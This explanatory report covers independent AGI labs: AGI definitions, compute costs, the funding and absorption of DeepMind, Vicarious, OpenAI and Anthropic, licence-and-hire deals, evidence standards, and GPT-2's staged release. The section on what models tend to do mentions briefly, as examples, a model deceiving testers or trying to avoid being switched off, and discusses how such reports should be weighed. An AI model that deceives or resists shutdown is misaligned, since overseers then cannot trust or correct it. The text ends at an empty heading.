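# Independent AGI labs and the pressures of competing with large AI developers

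## What an independent AGI lab is and what it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, though there is no agreed test for it. An independent AGI lab is a company or research group that aims to build AGI and is not owned or run by a large technology company or frontier developer. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models of their time, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 2026. The first independent labs appeared around 2010, but there were few until 2024, when many well-known researchers began leaving the big companies and investors began giving them hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, often before they had anything to sell.

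The press and investors call this newer group neolabs. Fortune (2026) uses the word for a new generation of frontier labs, following the success of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Kate Clark, in a Wall Street Journal article reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2026), stresses that they put long-term research and new models ahead of immediate profit. *The Rise of NeoLabs*, Kotite and Rosenberg's June 2026 report for the venture capital firm Radical Ventures, adds that the founders typically come from leading AI companies or universities. Many neolabs work on biology, materials or robots and are not trying to build AGI, so "neolab" and "independent AGI lab" are not interchangeable.

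### Where the definitions blur

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and then to Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, who coined it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. Several definitions have followed. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard, adapts human psychological tests to ten areas of cognition, and scores OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%.

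These definitions measure different things, so the same system can count as AGI under one and not under another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested one strong claim against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. It held only under the family that counts task performance. It failed under three others, including the one that measures how efficiently a system learns new skills. The result under the economic family was inconclusive because there wasn't enough data on whether AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so another reader might score some cases differently, but the split follows from what each definition counts.

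The term "AGI" can also have financial consequences. Willison (2026) traced it through the agreements between OpenAI and Microsoft. One version let Microsoft keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until an expert panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The companies dropped the AGI condition in April 2026. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same about the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, test or threshold.

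"Independent" is not much easier to define. OpenAI began in 2015 as a small research group outside the large companies, and Anthropic began in 2021 when seven people left OpenAI. Both would have counted as independent AGI labs then, and both are frontier developers now. Some young companies are already hard to classify. *The Neolab Wild West* (Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues, 2026), written for the venture firm NEA, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as "frontier generalists", along with the start-up Humans& and Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever announced in 2024.

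Ownership is also a narrow measure of independence. According to Radical Ventures, the chipmaker Nvidia invests in new model developers more often than any venture capital firm. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that Nvidia and Samsung backed Advanced Machine Intelligence, the Paris start-up of the AI pioneer Yann LeCun. Google's parent company has also invested in some neolabs. A lab with such investors may be free of any other company's management and still depend on a large company for chips, money or both.

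### From money to a model

To train a model, a developer adjusts billions of numbers inside it, called parameters, until its outputs fit a very large body of data. Most of the cost is for compute, the computing power used to train and run models. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, shows that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Chips' performance per dollar improves by about 49% a year, which is far too slow to offset that growth, so the cost of training grows 3.5-fold a year.

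A lab can't turn money into compute immediately. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates its up-front cost at $38 billion. Few start-ups would build one, so most rent space and compete for it with customers who can sign larger and longer contracts. Radical Ventures calls guaranteed computing capacity over several years, rather than capital, the real constraint on neolabs.

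Private neolabs rarely publish accounts, but two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to when they went public in January 2026. Epoch AI compared their figures with rougher estimates for Anthropic, based on press reports of the company's projections.

| Share of total expenses | MiniMax, Jan–Sept 2025 | Z.ai, Jan–June 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and training | 45% | 59% | 42% |
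| Compute for serving users | 12% | 3% | 28% |
| Staff | 15% | 23% | 30%, including other costs |
| Other | 27% | 15% | counted with staff |
| Revenue, compared with expenses | 17% | 9% | 46% |

Compute took more than half of spending at all three, which fits Radical's estimate for neolabs. They differed more in how much of their costs customers covered (bottom row). Anthropic's customers covered nearly half of its costs in 2025, while Z.ai's covered less than a tenth.

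Researchers are a smaller expense, but a new lab needs them first because they are what investors pay for. Sina Tech's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), a Chinese edition of a report by the venture firm Leonis Capital, likens the pricing of a neolab to an auction of people who have left big companies. With no revenue to judge, investors look at who founded the lab and who has agreed to join. These people can leave again, and Radical says incumbents offer them ten times their pay.

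Training data used to be mostly text from the internet, but developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This requires practice environments and verifiers, which check whether an attempt succeeded. A verifier for a business plan is much harder to write than one for a sum. In some fields, the verifier is a laboratory instrument that measures whether a molecule bound to its target. Joshi and colleagues think a small lab's best chance is to focus on a single field where it owns the data, the environment and the verifier. NEA invests in such labs, so the argument also promotes its investments, and it suits a specialist better than a lab that wants to build general intelligence.

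The last input is money for the next round of training, from customers or investors. At the largest developers, customers now pay for much of it. Epoch AI (2026) put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Expected revenue also helps a company borrow. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centres, much of it arranged before the company's sales began to grow rapidly. A lab without customers has little to borrow against, so it has to persuade investors to fund it again, usually before its research has produced anything they can measure.

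### Why falling behind costs more

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) explained in *The longest training run* why a lab that is short of chips can't make up for it by training on a small cluster for two or three years. A rival can start later, with better chips and algorithms, and still finish ahead.

Suppose a lab has a fixed budget and a date by which it wants the best possible model. It trains for *L* years up to that date, using the chips and methods it had at the start. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate *g* per year, the useful computation in the finished model is proportional to *L* × e^(−*gL*). The first factor increases with the length of the run, while the second accounts for the improvement the lab gave up by fixing its equipment and methods *L* years before the end. The product is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. In a later update, Epoch AI estimated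 that algorithms improve threefold a year and that hardware improves 1.35-fold a year for the same price. These estimates make *g* about 1.4 and the best training length about 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

The model is simple, and *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* disputes it. The paper found that past runs fell within all but the shortest of the model's upper limits, but the data did not support the model's account of how researchers behave, so the exact number of months is doubtful. Beyond some point, extra time is still a poor substitute for extra chips, as long as chips and methods keep improving quickly.

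A lab that falls behind needs more money to catch up. If a frontier training run costs $1 billion today, a round number for illustration, and that cost grows 3.5 times a year, a lab that is ready a year late needs $3.5 billion to match the frontier at that time, and a lab two years late needs about $12 billion. Meanwhile, Epoch estimates that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls by about three quarters each year. A small lab can therefore afford to reproduce what the leaders did some time ago, and Joshi and colleagues note that developers of openly available models have copied every major design advance of the past three years. But customers can buy the leaders' newest model, and investors will compare the lab with that one. Radical Ventures lists this moving target among the main risks of investing in neolabs, and gives the example of the coding start-ups Magic and Poolside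 compared with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

In June 2026 Radical counted nearly $400 billion in total funding for the frontier labs, roughly 27 times the total of about $15 billion for the neolabs pursuing general intelligence. Radical is an interested party, since it lists World Labs, Reka and Ricursive Intelligence among its holdings and, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, led the $1.2 billion first round of Discovery Loop, the company of Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean. But the comparison does not make its own investments look good, and the frontier lab total is plausible, since PitchBook (2026) put Anthropic's fundraising alone at $126.8 billion. The neolab total depends more on who is counting. Radical finds just over 40 neolabs of all kinds, with $40 billion between them, while Leonis Capital, which includes robotics and AI for science, finds 119 with $94.3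 billion.

Most neolabs try to close such a gap by betting on a different method, rather than on scale, that would need less compute or achieve more with it. Until the method works, their investors have little evidence to judge them by. Leonis compares them with biotechnology start-ups, which also spend for years before they have a product. But a drug company goes through clinical trials with fixed endpoints and regulatory review at each stage, and investors can revalue it every time. AI labs have no comparable process, so their investors, customers and the public have to judge their claims about their models by the evidence they provide.

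### A ladder of evidence

That support comes in seven main kinds, roughly from weakest to strongest.

A bare announcement is the weakest evidence. The company puts its reputation behind the claim, which may be true, but outsiders have nothing to check. A live or recorded demonstration is slightly stronger because, unless it was staged, the system did the task at least once. Outsiders still don't know how often it fails, because the company picked the example.

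Self-published scores are more useful. A score on a named benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) allows comparison with other models and gives critics a specific claim to challenge. But the company chose the benchmark, the settings and the number of attempts. The questions may also have leaked into the training data, in which case a high score partly reflects memorization. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn that many good benchmarks are fully public and exposed to this problem. They want private test questions and an independent audit of the tasks and results.

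An API gives outsiders access to a model over the internet, so they can ask it their own questions and quickly find out whether it is any good at their work. But they see only its answers. The company runs the system and can change it overnight, attach tools to it, or pass the questions to a different model.

Third-party evaluation means that someone other than the developer runs the test, preferably with questions the developer has never seen. This removes much of the room for selective reporting, but scores still depend on how the test is set up. When the non-profit ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that come without instructions, the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that passes the task to the model and carries out its moves. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. AGI Society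 reports both figures, and both are legitimate. A reader who sees only one will get the wrong idea, so it matters which set-up and model version the evaluator used, and who paid.

Open weights allow more thorough checks, because anyone can download the model's trained parameters and run them. The developer can no longer alter the model being tested, and a false score tends to come out once enough people have tried to repeat it. However, people cannot tell from the weights what data went into the model or what the training cost. The best evidence for claims about data and cost, or for a claim that a new method works better than the old one, is independent reproduction, where another team follows the description and gets the same result. This is also the rarest evidence, because the other team would have to pay for its own training run and can usually afford only a small one.

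The order is approximate, since a careful private test through an API can reveal more about a model's ability than downloadable weights that nobody has examined. A low position also doesn't prove that a lab has something to hide, because open weights give competitors the product and a full description of a method gives them the research idea the lab is betting on.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

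Statements about performance describe how well a model does a task, such as how many programming problems it solved or whether it beat a rival's model at mathematics. Statements about behaviour describe what a model does unprompted or under test, such as deceiving a tester or trying to avoid being switched off. Burnell and colleagues make the same distinction between what a system can do and "what it will tend to do", and they exclude the latter from their measurements because they treat it as a separate field of study.

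The ladder applies to both kinds, but claims about behaviour are harder to move up it. A benchmark has an answer key, while a report that a model lied needs the full instructions the model received, the record of what it did and the number of attempts. The number of attempts matters because the same model can respond very differently to the same prompt. Lying once in three attempts is a different finding from lying once in ten thousand, but a striking transcript looks the same in either case. Often the behaviour appeared in an early version that the company never released, so outsiders with access to the finished product may be unable to reproduce it.

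Both kinds of statement serve as evidence and as advertising. A record score attracts customers, staff and the next investor. An alarming account of a model's behaviour can do the same, since it implies that the model is powerful and its maker candid. But it can also frighten off customers and invite regulation, so it would be an odd thing to invent. A lab with no revenue has an obvious motive to advertise in these ways, but large companies also raise money on their statements, and Huang's company sells the chips on which most of the industry trains. Aguilera Briones says of definitions of AGI that an author's interest in the verdict does not make it false. The same is true of these statements, though such an interest is a reason to ask for stronger evidence.

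## How the first independent labs were funded and absorbed, 2010 to 2024

When the first independent AGI labs opened in 2010, most AI researchers avoided the subject. Earlier researchers had promised thinking machines several times and lost their funding when they couldn't deliver them, so narrow problems such as reading handwriting were safer for a career. Shane Legg later said that talking about AGI in the early 2000s put a person on the "lunatic fringe".

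The people who discussed AGI anyway had their own small institutions. A 2006 workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, led to an annual AGI conference, which first met at the University of Memphis in 2008. Ben Goertzel, an American mathematician who still helps steer the conference, had founded the start-up Webmind, where Legg worked for a time. Goertzel went on to lead OpenCog, an open-source framework for general reasoning, and later founded SingularityNET, a project to distribute AI through blockchains. None of these efforts brought in money on the scale of a large company's research budget. The society that runs the conference still relies partly on donations of digital assets from independent developers.

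DeepMind and Vicarious, which both started in 2010, looked instead for a few very rich people who already believed in AGI. Demis Hassabis, a games designer and former chess prodigy with a doctorate in neuroscience, spent a year trying to get invited to speak at the Singularity Summit, a conference that the investor Peter Thiel funded. He wanted the lecture as a way to get a minute with Thiel, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine investigation that draws on 25 mostly anonymous sources. DeepMind, which Hassabis founded with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, then raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel.

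Vicarious had similar connections. One founder, D. Scott Phoenix, came from Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund. The other, Dileep George, had been chief technology officer of Numenta, a company that tried to build software based on how the brain works. Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz joined the board, and Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos all invested. Backers like these could wait years for a product, but there were few of them, and a lab that wanted their attention had a reason to produce results that people outside the field could appreciate.

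### Vicarious and the CAPTCHA claim

CAPTCHAs are puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs, and in 2013 most asked visitors to type a string of distorted letters. That October, Vicarious (2013) announced that its software solved them with "success rates up to 90%", including versions from Google, Yahoo and PayPal. Researchers consider a CAPTCHA scheme broken if a program can solve it only 1% of the time. Phoenix said that deep neural networks relied on brute force, while Vicarious's system, the Recursive Cortical Network, needed very little data or computing power. Moskovitz said the company was "at the forefront of building the first truly intelligent machines". Vicarious released no paper with the announcement, and outsiders could not run the system.

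Yann LeCun, then a professor at New York University, had spent decades working on the neural networks that Phoenix was disparaging. On Google+, he called the announcement "a textbook example of AI hype of the worst kind". He wrote that only spammers cared about breaking CAPTCHAs, and that a company that makes up its own test doesn't risk being beaten by a rival. He argued that recognising objects in photographs was much harder, and that deep learning could already do it. He told journalists to ignore start-ups' vague claims unless they came with leading results on a widely accepted benchmark, such as the ImageNet image recognition contest. Hype, he added, was often meant to impress investors and had already "killed" AI about four times in five decades.

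George replied that CAPTCHAs contain many of the problems that make vision hard in general, and that results on standard benchmarks would follow. The 90% came from 10,000 puzzles downloaded from Google's reCAPTCHA service, and he posted a link to them. He dated the download 5 November. The year must be 2012 or earlier, because members of a mailing list had copied the exchange by 28 October 2013, so the puzzles were at least most of a year old. Rivals could then try the same test, which answered part of LeCun's complaint, but nobody outside Vicarious could check its score.

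Reactions to the announcement varied. Popular Science's *CAPTCHA is Dead, But the AI Winter Lives On* called it "a textbook example of managed expectations", and Vicarious had said that commercial uses were many years away. On the mailing list of Numenta, George's old company, Jeff (2013), in *Vicarious AI breaks CAPTCHA 'Turing test'*, advised colleagues to "under-promise and over-deliver". A few months later, in *Hyping Artificial Intelligence, Yet Again* (2014), the psychologist Gary Marcus quoted LeCun's post to criticize another excited news story.

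The full method appeared in *Science* four years later. The Recursive Cortical Network has built-in assumptions that most neural networks have to learn from data. It treats a letter as separate from its background and represents the letter's outline separately from its surface. Given an image, it infers which arrangement of letters could have produced it, even when letters overlap. Because of these built-in assumptions, the system doesn't need thousands of examples of distorted As to recognise a new one.

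With one model for all styles, Vicarious' system solved 66.6% of reCAPTCHAs, 64.4% of BotDetect's puzzles, 57.4% of Yahoo's and 57.1% of PayPal's. The company's *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) explains that the system reached "up to 90%" only when the researchers tuned a model to a single style. People solve 87.4% of reCAPTCHAs, according to Inside Science.

The system's data efficiency was more impressive. For reCAPTCHA, it learned from five clean examples of each character. The team compared it with a conventional neural network, which scored 89.9% but needed 2.3 million training images and did much worse when the spacing between letters changed slightly. *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency*, by George, Lehrach and colleagues, is best known for its claim of 300-fold data efficiency. That figure comes from a different task, a benchmark for reading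 text in everyday scenes, on which the system also beat deep neural networks.

The paper vindicated George on several points. The system existed, broke CAPTCHAs by a wide margin, and needed very little data. Vicarious also published a version of the code and tested the system on a recognised scene-text benchmark, as LeCun had demanded. However, 90% was the best score rather than a typical one, which a reader of the 2013 press release could easily have missed.

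LeCun had mainly doubted that solving CAPTCHAs would lead to further progress, and the paper did not settle that question. Vicarious did not list ImageNet among its data sets. Deep learning was still more accurate when training images were plentiful, and anyone can generate CAPTCHAs by the million. By then Vicarious was also more modest, describing the work as "one small step on the long path towards more general intelligences".

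Vicarious never took a much larger step in public. By 2022 it was supplying robots to industry as a paid service. That year Intrinsic, a robotics software company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, agreed to buy the business. Phoenix and a group of engineers went to Intrinsic, while George took a smaller team to DeepMind. ChannelE2E's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robots-as-a-Service Company Vicarious* (2022) reported that Vicarious had raised $250 million. The companies did not disclose the sale price, so it is unclear whether the backers recovered their money. Intrinsic later cut 40 jobs, nearly a fifth of its staff, according to Victor's *Alphabet Job Cuts Widen to Robotics Subsidiary*. In 2026 Intrinsic became a unit of Google.

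### Why DeepMind sold

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Hodson puts the price at $600 million and the return for Thiel and other early investors at 5,000%. DeepMind had plenty of cash at the time, according to Hodson, and Hassabis planned to pay for the research by designing games.

Computing power seems to have decided the sale of DeepMind to Google. Musk also tried to buy the company, but according to a *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, on the forum LessWrong, he lost mainly because Google could credibly promise enough compute. Musk's ability to raise the money looked doubtful without Thiel's support. The reviewer adds that OpenAI and Anthropic later showed that an independent company could raise enough, though with difficulty. Hassabis had no such example when he was negotiating in 2013.

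He did try to keep control of the research. One of Hodson's sources described a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, under which a panel called the Ethics Board would govern any AGI technology DeepMind built. All three founders reportedly sat on it. Five years later the companies still hadn't published the members' names, so outsiders could not judge how much the panel would restrain Google.

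The sale to Google gave DeepMind funding that a games business probably could not have provided. DeepMind's accounts for 2017 show that it spent £200 million on staff alone and lost £282 million, even after billing other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services. That loss was more than half of what Google had paid for the whole company.

Even so, Hassabis and Suleyman tried to separate DeepMind from Google. According to Mallaby's account in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), they persuaded LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards an independent DeepMind, and lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to release it. Google kept DeepMind and in 2023 merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI group. Hoffman's pledge would have covered less than three years of DeepMind's losses at the 2017 rate, and training costs were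 rising quickly.

### OpenAI and the price of compute

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in late 2015, partly in response to Google's purchase of DeepMind. They did not want one company to dominate the field. Altman and Brockman planned to raise $100 million, but Musk thought that would sound "hopeless" and proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment. OpenAI (2024) disclosed during a legal fight with Musk that the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from him and a little over $90 million from other donors.

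By early 2017 the founders had started to calculate how much compute AGI might require. They concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, many times what donors had given in total. They agreed that they needed a for-profit company, but not on who would run it. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board, and to be chief executive. He withheld funding during the talks, and Hoffman paid for salaries and operations. In January 2018, according to a timeline that OpenAI published later, Musk said that OpenAI was certain to fail unless it merged with his car company, Tesla. He left the next month. In December he wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

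OpenAI selected and published these emails to defend itself in court. They are still good evidence on cost, because Musk and his opponents agreed about it while disagreeing about nearly everything else.

In March 2019, OpenAI set up OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company controlled by the non-profit's board. OpenAI (2019) said that it would have to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, staff and supercomputers, and that no existing legal form suited it. Investors and employees could make money up to a limit, and anything above it would go to the non-profit. The limit for the first investors was 100 times their stake, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected lower limits in later rounds.

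Other rules formally protected the mission. Only a minority of the board could hold a financial stake, and those members could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the non-profit's purpose. OpenAI also repeated a promise to merge with another organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid "a competitive race which would make it hard to prioritize safety". At the time it had about 100 employees and no commercial product.

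Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. In the announcement (OpenAI, 2019), Brockman wrote that building a product was the most obvious way to cover costs but would change the company's focus. OpenAI would instead license some of its technology, with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling it. Vanian (2019) wrote in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* that $1 billion was very little compared with what OpenAI expected to need. OpenAI nevertheless released a product, ChatGPT, within three and a half years, and much of the company's work came to focus on it.

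The founders later restructured OpenAI again, so that the non-profit's board no longer had sole control over the business (Fortune, 2026). Musk sued, alleging that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves. In May 2026 a jury found that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The ruling did not settle whether the founders had promised to keep OpenAI a non-profit. The company was worth $852 billion by then.

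OpenAI had avoided becoming a subsidiary like DeepMind, but in exchange it depended on a single large company for both computers and capital while it had few customers.

### Anthropic as a precedent

Anthropic's seven founders, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, kept OpenAI's belief that larger models trained on more data become more capable. They made safety central to how they presented the company.

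Anthropic's first money came from people much like the backers of DeepMind and Vicarious. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on the risks of AI, led a $124 million round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. In 2022 Anthropic raised $580 million, most of it from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its affiliates. FTX collapsed that November, and its administrators later sold the Anthropic shares to repay creditors. By 2023 training a frontier model cost more than a few wealthy supporters could easily provide. That year Amazon promised up to $4 billion and Google up to $2 billion, and both also supplied computing power. Anthropic stayed independent in the sense that neither company owned it, much as OpenAI had after Microsoft invested in it.

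Investors now treat the two companies as proof that a new lab can reach the frontier. Radical Ventures calls them "existence proofs" and points out how little money they needed at first. Together they raised $5.3 billion in the seven years between OpenAI's founding and the launch of ChatGPT, about a seventh of what neolabs raised in the year before Radical's June 2026 report.

That precedent is weaker than it looks. Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-3, then the leading language model, and started a rival within about a year of GPT-3's release. The frontier was also much cheaper to reach then. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimates, a frontier training run in 2026 costs roughly 500 times what it cost in 2021. A list of successful labs also leaves out those with similar founders and plans that did not succeed. Three of those gave up their independence within six months of each other in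 2024.

### How a licence-and-hire deal works

In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company pays a start-up for the right to use its models and code, and hires its founders and the researchers it wants, without buying the company. The licence is usually non-exclusive, so the start-up can keep using its models and code. The start-up may also agree, sometimes for a further fee, not to sue over the hiring. The new employees' salaries and shares come on top of the payment to the start-up.

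The start-up then has a large sum of cash and far fewer researchers. Its board can pass the cash to shareholders through a dividend or a share buyback. How much each investor gets depends on the terms of their shares and how much the board keeps to run the business. The company keeps its name and some of its staff and customers, often under a new chief executive. It may still own its models, but most of the people who could build better ones have left.

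In an ordinary purchase, the buyer pays for all the shares and takes on the company's debts and lawsuits. If the purchase is large enough, both sides must also notify competition authorities and wait for permission. A buyer can avoid much of this by taking a licence and making a set of job offers instead. Radical Ventures warns that such complex deals may "exclude or limit" the money that reaches investors. Employees can also do badly if they stay behind with shares in a company that has lost its main reason to grow.

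Inflection, Adept and Character.AI were the best-known examples of 2024. Suleyman left Google and founded Inflection in 2022 with Hoffman and the researcher Karén Simonyan. Inflection made a chatbot called Pi. Adept, led by David Luan, was building agents to operate ordinary office software. Character.AI let people talk to invented characters. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had built chatbots at Google, and Shazeer had co-written the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models. The companies did not announce the full terms, so the sums below are from press reports of the time.

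| | Inflection | Adept | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner and date | Microsoft, March 2024 | Amazon, June 2024 | Google, August 2024 |
| Raised beforehand | about $1.5 billion | about $415 million | about $190 million |
| Reported payment | about $650 million | about $330 million | about $2.7 billion |
| Who left | Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the staff | Luan, other founders and part of the team | Shazeer, De Freitas and about 30 researchers |
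| Reported result for investors | 1.1 to 1.5 times their money | roughly their money back | about 2.5 times the value set in 2023 |
| What remained | a business selling AI to companies | a small company selling agents | the chatbot service, with most of its staff |

Microsoft's payment was less than half of what Inflection had raised, so investors could have made a profit only if the company also had a lot of unspent money. Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection, was on Microsoft's board at the time of the deal.

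Competition authorities looked at all three deals, but only after the staff had moved. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority made the clearest ruling. In September 2024, it decided that hiring Inflection's team and licensing its technology counted as a merger under British law, then cleared it because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. The European Commission had also viewed the deal as a merger, but dropped its review after a court ruling on another merger limited its power to examine such cases. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission asked about the Inflection and Adept deals, and the Justice Department reportedly began examining Google's agreement with Character.AI in 2025.

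The British decision matters most for later deals because it means a company cannot avoid UK merger law merely by not buying shares. But if a regulator considers only whether a small lab is already a strong competitor, most independent labs will not qualify, because their value lies in what they might build later. Radical reports that scrutiny of these arrangements is increasing. Even so, in May 2026 Google DeepMind agreed to pay about $100 million to license technology from Contextual AI and hire more than 20 of its researchers, including its chief executive, according to Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026).

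### Too expensive to continue, or a good price

These exits may have happened because the founders could not pay for the next model, or because a large company offered them more than independence was worth.

Adept fits the cost explanation best. When it announced the deal, it said its original plan would have required devoting much of its attention to raising money for models. Founders leaving for a large company have an obvious reason to blame the market, but the investors' outcome also supports this explanation. They only got their stake back, which is a poor return in the middle of an AI boom.

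Inflection's case is less clear. It had raised $1.3 billion only nine months before the Microsoft deal, so it could probably have paid for another model. Funding the one after that would have been harder, because Pi earned little, OpenAI and Google were spending far more, and investors in a third round would have had to believe that Inflection could catch up. The most recent backers received 1.1 times their investment, which suggests the deal was more a retreat than a success, though it may have been both for Suleyman, who became head of Microsoft's consumer AI business.

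Character.AI's investors did well, and Shazeer reportedly made hundreds of millions of dollars. The company also said it would make more use of other developers' models, because so many good ones had become available. Although it had millions of users, it no longer thought it worthwhile to pay for all of its own training.

The cost of compute therefore explains more of these exits than greed does, though not because the companies had run out of cash. Founders could see that each model would cost several times as much as the last, and they left while they still had something to sell. DeepMind made a similar choice ten years earlier, with money in the bank. Hassabis then spent years trying to reverse it, so he clearly didn't think the price made up for losing control. In 2026 he told Axios that DeepMind was under no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions" about earning money, while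 OpenAI, still independent, was testing advertisements and projecting a loss of $14 billion for the year.

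## Public reports of dangerous or strange model behaviour, 2019 to 2025

In February 2019, a month before OpenAI set up its capped-profit company, it announced a language model, GPT-2, and withheld the full version because people might misuse it. OpenAI was still far smaller than Google, which had published a language model called BERT less than six months earlier and let anyone download it. OpenAI's decision started an argument about whether the developer was warning the public or advertising to it, and the same argument has followed many alarming reports since.

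### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the web. It could continue an opening line for several coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI warned that people could use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and produce spam or abuse in bulk. It published a much smaller version and a technical paper, but withheld the full weights, the training code and the data. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. It also reported that GPT-2 sometimes described fires burning under water, that getting a good sample took a few tries, and that only about half the attempts were reasonable even on familiar subjects.

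The digital rights group EFF complained that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before outside researchers could. Headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed. OpenAI had listed possible harms without assessing in detail how likely they were. EFF also rejected the term "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security. There, a researcher who finds a flaw keeps it quiet until the manufacturer has fixed it, then publishes. But no manufacturer could fix the public's willingness to believe fake text, and OpenAI had set no date for releasing the model.

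Hugh Zhang (2019), in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which does little harm because everyone knows that photographs can be faked. Zhang also pointed out that in OpenAI's showpiece, a story about English-speaking unicorns, the animals had one horn in one sentence and four in the next. Zhang at first thought OpenAI's unselected samples were much worse than the ones it had promoted, but one of GPT-2's creators replied that Zhang had linked to the wrong page of samples. Zhang then corrected the article to say that the two sets were much closer in quality. The raw samples were public, so that part of the dispute ended quickly.

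OpenAI also had defenders. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a former intern at the company addressed the charge that it was seeking hype. In 2016 the writer had searched the output of an earlier kind of model for a single plausible sentence, and was "pretty shocked" by GPT-2's unicorn story. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that developers had to consider misuse before they released anything. OpenAI's description of what GPT-2 could do was accurate, though the charge of hype is plausible because the company was about to ask investors for billions of dollars and had good reason to want attention.

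In May 2019 OpenAI switched to what it called a staged release, publishing progressively larger versions and watching for problems between releases. According to MIT Technology Review, the February version was 8% of the size of the full model, and the May version was roughly a quarter. A version half the full size came out in August, and the full model followed nine months after the first announcement. Universities and other partners studied the larger versions before their public release.

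By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large. Withholding the weights could therefore delay misuse by months at most. But several of the other groups also held back their largest models, so OpenAI influenced how others in the field behaved.

The research partners found that the concern about fake text was reasonable. In a Cornell study, a person picked out GPT-2's better articles, as a real propagandist would, and 72% of one group of readers judged them credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company considered it too unreliable to use alone.

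When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but said it could not know about every threat. The full model was only slightly more convincing than the version already available, with a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72. These findings don't settle whether OpenAI was right to wait, because the full model had been unavailable for most of the period and well-written spam would be hard to identify as a model's work. Outsiders could eventually confirm what GPT-2 could do, but they could not test the prediction that releasing it immediately would have caused harm.

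The Axios article *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* later described the decision as signalling OpenAI's retreat from fully open releases. Many later reports of strange behaviour involved models that outsiders could use only through an API, but one of the oddest involved a model that anyone could download.

### Hermes 3 and "amnesia mode"

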